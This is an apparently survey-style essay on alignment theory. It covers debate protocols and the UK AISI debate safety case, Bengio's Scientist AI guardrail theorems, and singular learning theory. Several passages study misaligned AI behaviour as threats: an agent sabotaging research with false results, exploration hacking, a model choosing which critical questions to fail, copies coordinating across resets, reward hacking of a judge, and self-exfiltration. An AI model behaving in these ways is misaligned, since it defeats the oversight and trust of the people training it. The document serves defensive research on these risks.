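Cheng and colleagues' theory contains another case where the order of limits matters. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10%, and a wrong one 60%. If training reaches the optimum with a penalty of strength β, and β then goes to zero, the two correct answers end at 75% and 25%, which preserves their original ratio. With no penalty, the more common correct answer grows faster and eventually takes all the probability. In a finite run with a tiny β, probability first concentrates on that answer,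 and the penalty takes time of at least order 1/β to reverse this.

Their experiments show some concentration. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies in the model's answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On several benchmarks, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the model initially rarely solved, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Average performance on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to rare answers, and a developer who needs to know whether training has removed a rare harmful answer has to check a large number of samples.

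## What does debate need from training to produce honest answers?

Preference training depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate for questions where people can't. One AI answers a question, a second AI argues against the answer, and a human judge decides who won. Training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than truths, the model should learn to answer honestly.

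In recursive debate, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one AI has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first cites a library's documentation in its defense, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge only has to check which version is installed. If every claim splits into nine subclaims and the debate goes five levels deep, the full argument has 59,049 claims at the bottom level, but a single debate reaches only one of them.

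### Asymptotic guarantees

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to justify debate with asymptotic guarantees, under which training meets a specification if it has enough resources. Its alignment team's 2025 research agenda lists good human data, training time and network capacity as examples. The specification here is honesty, which in the debate proofs means giving correct answers.

In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes the team's preferred approach, a middle way between experiments on current models and full formal verification. Researchers prove that a training method is safe once it has converged, then collect evidence that a particular run has converged, since the proof doesn't cover this. Experiments may be too weak, because nobody can test every case in advance. Full formal verification would prove that a particular model meets the specification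 on every input, for example that it never writes code with a hidden backdoor, but this is probably too hard.

### The four claims of the debate safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

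| Claim | Main support | Does a theorem about debate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | Rewards have levelled off, and the model has not missed better strategies | Only in part: it shows that good players of limited size exist, but not that training finds them |
| The game rewards correct answers | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | Yes, if the arguments are stable and the judges reliable |
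| The behaviour persists in deployment | Training continues on the agent's real tasks | No, this rests on continued convergence |
| Being right most of the time is enough | Limits on what the agent can do | No, this rests on the setting |

In the first claim, playing well means reaching an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that spells out every possible argument and has a judge check every branch. Debate should give nearly the same answers with much less work. But even the full process could give wrong answers, because some knowledge, such as good taste in research, may be hard to defend step by step, and a debater could use the same term to mean different things in different subclaims.

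### Flaws that neither debater can find

The original theory of debate assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. For real debaters, the main difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

An argument that takes polynomial time to produce can take exponential time to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime. The dishonest debater still claims that it is, splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To identify an interval that does contain one, the honest debater would have to factor x, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently on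 an ordinary computer. Arguments that are this hard to refute also appeared in earlier experiments with human debaters.

Choosing subclaims at random is impractical. If each level has nine subclaims and one of them is false, a five-level debate finds the flaw on average once in 59,049 attempts.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the bet is right and loses if it is wrong.

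Suppose a false argument rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. So the estimator no longer has to find the flaw, and the prover gains nothing from hiding it.

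However, the same strategy can defeat a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, an estimator can still predict that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Its answer to the main question is then completely wrong, but each probability is off by only 0.1. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on every detail.

The exact condition is that the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρe. An argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims fails has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most of nine studies support it, and six do. At least two of those six must be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which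 makes debate less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because every step matters, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for them.

Over d levels, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. In the example with nine studies and five levels, this is 243 debates instead of 59,049. The available reward also grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest prover who catches a late inconsistency recovers its earlier losses.

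The main theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as possible. Let δ be a small number. If the prover can answer all the subclaims, and the argument is stable, each on all but a fraction

δ/ρ^(d+1)

of questions, and neither player could gain that much reward by changing its strategy, then the prover answers more than 1 − 5δ of the questions correctly.

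These requirements are hard to meet. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, δ is 0.00002. With ρ = 3 and d = 5, the fraction is about 3 in 100 million. If rewards varied by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring an average that precisely would take more than 10 trillion debates. Training may produce honest answers well before this point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 130 million for q = 9, so the protocol suits arguments with only a few subclaims per level.

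An early version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors.

### Honesty as the best strategy on every question

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater answers every subclaim. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can calculate from the structure of the argument.

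If the first debater falsely claims that six of nine studies support its answer, at least two of those six claims must be false. The second debater doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the six at random finds a false claim at least a third of the time. Repeated over five levels, random picks expose a lie in at least 1 of 243 debates on average, so running about 1,120 debates will expose it with 99% probability.

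Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on each question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on people's judgments and has no information about how people reach them. In the example, if every level has ρ = 3 and the bottom claims are all different, any such protocol that is right 99% of the time needs at least 238 human judgments, however long training runs.

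### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The proofs show that the equilibrium is honest, but not that training reaches it. Reinforcement learning reinforces rare answers slowly, and it never reinforces a strategy that the model doesn't try. A debater might not discover a strong counterargument. A capable model might also deliberately avoid one so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In both cases, the reward can level off as if training had converged.

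Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. They don't know how to get one. One suggestion is to keep training the estimator against a fixed prover. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But this extra training could miss the same strategies as the original run.

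Learning theory offers limited help. If a loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), every local minimum is also a global one, and gradient descent provably gets close to it. Neural network losses are not convex, so a flat training curve shows at most that small changes to the weights no longer help. UK AISI hopes that singular learning theory, which models real neural networks more closely, will lead to stronger results.

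Even convexity would not guarantee that simple gradient descent reaches an equilibrium, because debate is a game between two players. Suppose one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Under gradient flow, the players circle it forever at a constant distance. With steps of size 0.1, their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps. Averaging their positions over time can find the equilibrium of this simple game, but no comparable result has been proved for debates between neural networks.

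### What a small error rate allows

Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate slightly below 100%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that gives a million answers makes about 100 mistakes. How dangerous these mistakes are depends on which questions the model gets wrong.

Suppose 50 of the million answers are critical. If the model's 100 mistakes fall at random, there is a 99.5% chance that all 50 are correct. A model that could choose its mistakes could get all 50 wrong. The usual theory treats failures as random, but UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a model that controls when it fails.

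Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting describes when random mistakes are tolerable. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. Let u be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions before the model is retrained, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most of order

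uk√T

The average per decision is uk/√T, so running 100 times as long cuts this average by a factor of ten. If the model starts making a new kind of mistake, retraining corrects it before the mistake does much harm. With an imperfect objective and a failure rate of f, the bound on the average never falls below about uf. That floor is acceptable if u is small, but retraining cannot undo a single catastrophic decision.

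Buhl and colleagues try to make their setting low-stakes. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre and use the paper only if it passes several debates. Sabotage should therefore succeed only if the agent takes several bad actions in the same run.

Suppose causing harm takes five bad actions in one run, each run has 5,000 actions, and the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If failures are independent, about one run in 6,000 contains five or more. But a model could have the same average failure rate by behaving perfectly in nine runs and taking five bad actions in the tenth. The safety case therefore also needs a limit on errors within each run, and something that stops copies of the agent from coordinating across resets. Repeating the final debate helps less if the agent has found an argument that fools the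 judge every time.

### Experiments with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate over a long training run in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic, played by the same model, raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers.

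More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true labels can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse with further training is valuable. The same problem arises when a weaker teacher trains a student.

However, this required limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, even against correct solutions, because the judge favoured length. In that version of the game, playing better meant being less honest, so convergence helps only if the game rewards correct answers.

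Debate also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, without training them. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

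Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. This is a concern for the safety case, which relies on AI models to simulate human judges. People's accuracy after debate was still only slightly better than guessing between two options, though they read short debates about a whole question rather than one small subclaim. None of these experiments used the prover-estimator protocol, so its stability assumption remains untested in training.

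### Objections to the safety case

In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the safety case, one reader argued that a complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people could verify, which may be nearly as hard as alignment itself. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so nobody would know when they were good enough. Buhl and colleagues consider it an advantage that exploration is a well-defined problem, since it concerns reward that a model fails to collect, while scheming is hard to define. A clear definition makes exploration easier to study, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody would know when to stop training.

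Another reader thought that two superhuman debaters would compete to manipulate the judge rather than explain difficult truths, and might escape their restrictions. In reply, one author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the case and was unsure whether honesty would win. But the author thought recursion would help, because a debater can lose over a single manipulative step and can't hide it among many other claims.

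A third concern was that debates would lead human judges to unfamiliar questions, where their judgment is unreliable. The team proposed looking for protocols that report uncertainty in such cases. This would limit which questions debate can answer, and the reader doubted that a system with these limits could compete with less cautious ones.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialize in industrial safety, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished system. Engineers judge an aircraft engine's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as its test results. Without evidence from the whole life of a system, a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already believes.

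This criticism applies only partly to the debate safety case, because its main evidence concerns how developers train the model. But the safety case includes little about earlier choices, such as pretraining data, that could affect whether a model explores honestly. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, and present it mainly as a way to identify what research is still missing.

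## Do guarantees about Bayesian posteriors cover trained networks?

Debate training aims at an equilibrium between two players, but gradient descent may circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators instead propose training towards a fixed target, the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the data.

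### The posterior and its approximation

A Bayesian reasoner gives every theory a prior probability and updates it with the rule

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data under the theory

where ∝ means "proportional to". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior. Suppose theory B is 10 bits longer than theory A, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable, but every new observation is twice as probable under B. After ten observations, the two theories are equally probable. If A gives some action a 1% chance of causing harm and B gives it 60%, the posterior prediction is the average, 30.5%. Ordinary training tends to settle on a single explanation, so a network might confidently answer 1%.

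Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for realistic questions, because the calculation sums over every theory and every fact that the question leaves open. A hundred unknown yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ combinations. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to estimate the answers, using examples generated from the theories. The training loss has a single minimum, at the correct probabilities. More compute can bring the network closer to that minimum without new real-world data.

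With finite compute, the network may get the details of a theory slightly wrong. Developers can allow for this by estimating the error and requiring a wider safety margin. The network may also miss a good theory entirely. The 2025 paper compares this to looking for mountains with only an altimeter: a searcher who hasn't stood everywhere can't rule out another mountain. In the example, a network that never found theory B would output 1% instead of 30.5%, and its loss on the theories it did find could still be close to zero. Including every theory scientists have already proposed would reduce the risk of missing one but not remove it. At the time of the paper, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

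### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio and colleagues, consists of a world model that generates theories and a network that answers questions by averaging over them. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training objective depends only on a fixed dataset, so training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. The claim that its answers converge to the posterior as compute grows is an asymptotic guarantee, like those researchers want for debate.

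*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a more formal argument. The work addresses the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimize outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work.

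The training data separate facts from claims so that the predictor does not learn to imitate the claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. The paper sets out requirements for this step but gives no algorithm.

### Safety in the limit

The developers specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so raising them by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

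The risk of a predictor Q is

a(Q) = (log-odds of H if Q answers behind the guardrail) − (log-odds of H if the system never answers)

or zero if this is negative. The posterior P supplies both probabilities. A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a limit A that the developers choose. An appendix to the paper gives the result for unlimited training:

a(Q) → a(P) ≤ A

This requires that the predictor reach the posterior and that a guardrail based on the posterior itself be adequate, meaning that a(P) is at most A.

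The paper assumes without proof that the predictor reaches the posterior. Gradient descent may not find the minimum, even if it is unique. The assumption also only requires the share of questions with a noticeable error to go to zero. At any finite time, a few rare questions can still have badly wrong answers, and the dangerous questions may be rare ones. A smaller problem is that if the posterior's estimate lies exactly at a hard threshold, a predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior can still release an answer that the ideal guardrail would withhold. A safety margin would deal with this.

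The guardrail's adequacy is also an assumption, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.001 and the increases add up, 10,000 answers raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. To keep the total increase at or below 1, each answer could add at most 0.0001 on average. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

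### A bound for every training step

A real run stops before the limit, and training might pass through dangerous predictors on the way there. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is meant to cover every step. It treats the trained predictor as random, because the starting weights and the batches are random, and sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. The bound is

probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps ≤ C × R

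R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at random initialization. C is a factor such that, at every training step, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C times what it was at initialization. The paper calls the existence of such a factor the "no-large-enrichment" condition.

After t steps, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, so it is also at most C × R. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

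Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harm requires it to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is small because training gets no signal from the consequences of deployment, so nothing makes it favour the dangerous predictors in a band. Formally, training must behave the same way if someone swaps the labels of two equally likely futures. They acknowledge that this requirement is strong and hard to test.

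### Which assumption carries the weight?

How informative the theorem is depends almost entirely on the size of C. The condition requires only that a finite C exist, and one always does in a computer with finite precision and a finite number of bands. But if C is as large as 1/R, the theorem only bounds the probability by 1, which is true of any probability. The paper describes the theorem as algebraic once the condition is granted and notes that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

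The two-weight model from the beginning shows how C can be small or very large without any signal from consequences. Suppose the two starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent moves the sum of the weights to 2 and does not change their difference. The difference has the same distribution among trained weights as among random weights that already sum to 2, so C is 1 for any set of predictors defined by the difference.

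Weight decay changes this by slowly shrinking the difference to zero, although it contains no information about consequences either. The difference is between −0.01 and 0.01 in about 0.56% of cases at initialization and in every case after long training, an enrichment by a factor of 177. In a model with 100 independent differences of this kind, the factor is about 10²²⁵.

So training can concentrate on an extremely rare set of predictors even when no signal favors that set, as the earlier results on implicit bias would suggest. Without such a signal, this set is less likely to be the dangerous one, since that would have to happen by accident, but this does not give a value for C.

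A second appendix tries to supply the number. It bounds the logarithm of the dangerous fraction in a band by a sum of three terms, minus a fourth:

- the enrichment that training causes through what the optimizer can detect, such as gradients and curvature
- the distortion from the choice of initialization
- the logarithm of the number of harmful error patterns
- minus the sparsity, which grows with the number of possible questions

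In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with d dimensions, and only m of these dimensions matter for the harm. Suppose d is a million, m is 100, and a dangerous predictor needs 1% of its squared error to fall in those 100 dimensions, compared with 0.01% by chance. The sparsity term is then about 18,100, meaning that only a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰ of random directions would be dangerous. Enrichment like that in the two-weight model adds about 5.2 per direction, so about 3,500 directions would cancel the sparsity term if they favoured the harmful pattern. Bengio and colleagues expect the enrichment to grow with m rather than d. They also warn that sparsity can collapse if the harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where weight decay has the most influence.

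R may not be tiny either. A network uses the same weights for many questions, so its errors are not independent. If one predictor in a thousand generally failed to recognize slow psychological harm, about one in a thousand could make all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. The paper notes that the theorem does not assume independence, but then the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is no evidence that R is small.

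An untrained network may be even worse. If it gives nearly the same answer to every question, it predicts the same risk whether or not the chatbot's reply is sent. The predicted risk therefore never rises, and the guardrail approves every reply. Such a network has a high loss, but R is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, so one bad band makes the bound useless. The appendix avoids this by treating each band separately and weighting it by how often training is in that band.

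Researchers could test the assumption by training many networks and searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Errors outside the guarantee

The argument covers only a predictor whose errors combine to cause harm as if it had a hidden goal. It does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between several predictors, or uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or compute. In a training run with a finite budget, uncoordinated errors may be a more common problem than coordinated ones.

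The bound also measures harm by the posterior's estimates. If the dataset contains too little information about some hazard, the posterior can underestimate it, and a predictor that does the same counts as safe. Longer training therefore doesn't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a predictor could influence the world through its own predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail might cause the failure, and several forecasts might each come true if published. They propose that the predictor treat publication as an outside intervention, and that separate code choose between self-fulfilling forecasts using criteria that people can inspect.

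They also discuss whether a network's answers reflect everything it has learned. The design encourages the answers to do so by having the predictor explain them with statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. But they acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because the network might contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader thought the line between agents and predictors was too sharp, because a system that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its highest-rated moves. Someone replied that training on long-term outcomes in the world favours outputs that cause those outcomes, while training for accuracy favours true answers, whatever people do with them. The reader agreed that this should reduce agency but expected the safeguards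 to fail at superhuman ability. Another commenter added that if a safer training method needs more compute to reach the same ability, the extra compute could bring back some of the agency.

The reply is convincing for a predictor that only answers questions. But Bengio told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could be used to build an agent on top of the predictor. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents.

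*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier bound by Bengio and collaborators on the probability of harm, which requires the true theory to be on the reasoner's list with a prior above zero, because no amount of data can raise a prior of zero. The post argues that checking this for an open-ended system is as hard as checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The 2026 theorem avoids the requirement by comparing the predictor with the posterior instead of the truth, but checking whether the posterior recognizes the dangers raises the same difficulty. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

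### Singular learning theory

Scientist AI would be trained to output a posterior. Singular learning theory uses a different posterior, over a network's weights, to describe networks that developers train in the ordinary way. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that safety researchers need such a theory because two models with the same training loss can behave differently once deployed.

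The theory compares regions of weight space. After n training examples, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average training loss at the best weights in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures complexity. The volume of weights whose loss is within h of the minimum shrinks roughly like h^λ as h shrinks. For a single weight w with loss w², these weights form an interval of length 2h^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the interval has length 2h^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. If h becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

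In classical statistics, where the loss curves in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. That would make a network with a billion weights extremely complex. But in the two-weight model, the loss doesn't change along (1, −1), so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Real networks have many such directions, and Hoogland sees this as one reason they do better on new data than classical theory predicts.

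The formula implies a crossover as the dataset grows. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. It has the lower free energy when

0.001n > 5 log n

which, for any dataset of realistic size, means n above about 54,500. With less data, the posterior favours the simpler solution even though it is less accurate. The change is fairly sudden. The more accurate solution has a probability of about 1% at 49,500 examples and 99% at 59,600.

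### Do the neglected terms matter?

The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, including a constant that can differ between solutions. The table shows how the crossover in the example moves if this constant favours the simpler solution.

| Neglected constant | Examples needed for the more accurate solution to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54,500 |
| 20 | 76,200 |
| 200 | 262,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,070,000 |

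In the last row, the constant matters far more than the complexity term, and more data would hardly change this. For the 15.1 trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining, log n is only about 30, so a complexity gap of 5 contributes about 150.

Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* argued in 2026 about how large these terms are in practice. One critic found it odd to explain how networks generalize from limited data with a theory that studies the limit of unlimited data. The critic guessed that, in most reasonable cases, networks already prefer the right solution at dataset sizes where the neglected terms are still larger than the ones the formula keeps, and was most confident of this for infinitely wide networks.

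A defender replied that the theory describes how the geometry of the average loss affects learning from finite datasets, and that textbook examples show these effects without enormous amounts of data. The defender added that physicists and statisticians regularly use similar expansions successfully, but that researchers have to run experiments because nobody can rule out in advance that the smaller terms matter. The critic answered that theorists could also estimate those terms or solve simple cases, and that experiments may mislead if the usual estimates of λ are inaccurate.

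Neither side gave measured values for the neglected terms in a large network. Until someone measures them, a predicted crossover such as 54,500 is at best a rough guide. The prediction that simpler solutions come before more accurate ones is less sensitive to a constant and easier to check.

### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

Even an exact formula for the posterior describes trained networks only if training reaches solutions with roughly the posterior's probabilities. In the two-weight model, plain gradient descent produces exact samples from the posterior when the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution that is also the prior. But if every run starts at (0, 0), or if weight decay has enough time to act, every run ends at (1, 1), while the posterior still contains a wide range of solutions.

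In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that simpler solutions take up more volume in weight space and are therefore easier for gradient descent to find. Others objected that the theory concerns Bayesian learning, which is a different process. The theory's defender agreed that it does not yet explain why trained networks generalize, and shows only that a very large Bayesian model need not generalize badly. But the defender expected the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent to be smaller than it looks, and expected the posterior probabilities of different regions to largely determine where gradient descent goes.

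Hoogland also acknowledges the gap. The research strategy is to derive predictions for an idealized Bayesian learner and then check them in networks trained with gradient descent, so researchers can treat the predictions as hypotheses and drop those that fail. It would be much riskier to infer that training is unlikely to find a dangerous solution because its posterior probability is low, since an ordinary training run may not follow those probabilities.

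### Does the path of training matter?

A posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so a Bayesian learner reaches the same conclusions in whatever order it sees the evidence. In 2022, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked whether neural networks are similar. If they are, different runs on the same data end in much the same model, and researchers can predict it from which solutions training favours overall. If the path matters, they also need to know what the network learned first. For example, a model that learns to value honesty before it understands that it is in training might turn out differently from one that learns these things in the opposite order.

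The evidence is mixed on whether a network's training path affects what it ends up learning. Vyas and colleagues found that early gradient noise had almost no lasting effect on what GPT-2-small learned, and weight decay erases nearly all of the starting weights in a run as long as *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining. But only three of Truong and colleagues' ten networks generalized at a weight decay of 2, and UK AISI notes that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some memorizing and others generalizing. The path may matter most in fine-tuning, which is usually too short for weight decay to remove the effects of the starting point.

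UK AISI asks in its research agenda which measurements distinguish these outcomes and which training conditions lead to each. It mentions the training loss and the learning coefficient as candidate measurements. Developers could track both during several runs with different random seeds, and compare how the finished models behave on questions outside the training data. If the models behave differently, a safety test of one provides little evidence about another, even when both were trained with the same data and settings.
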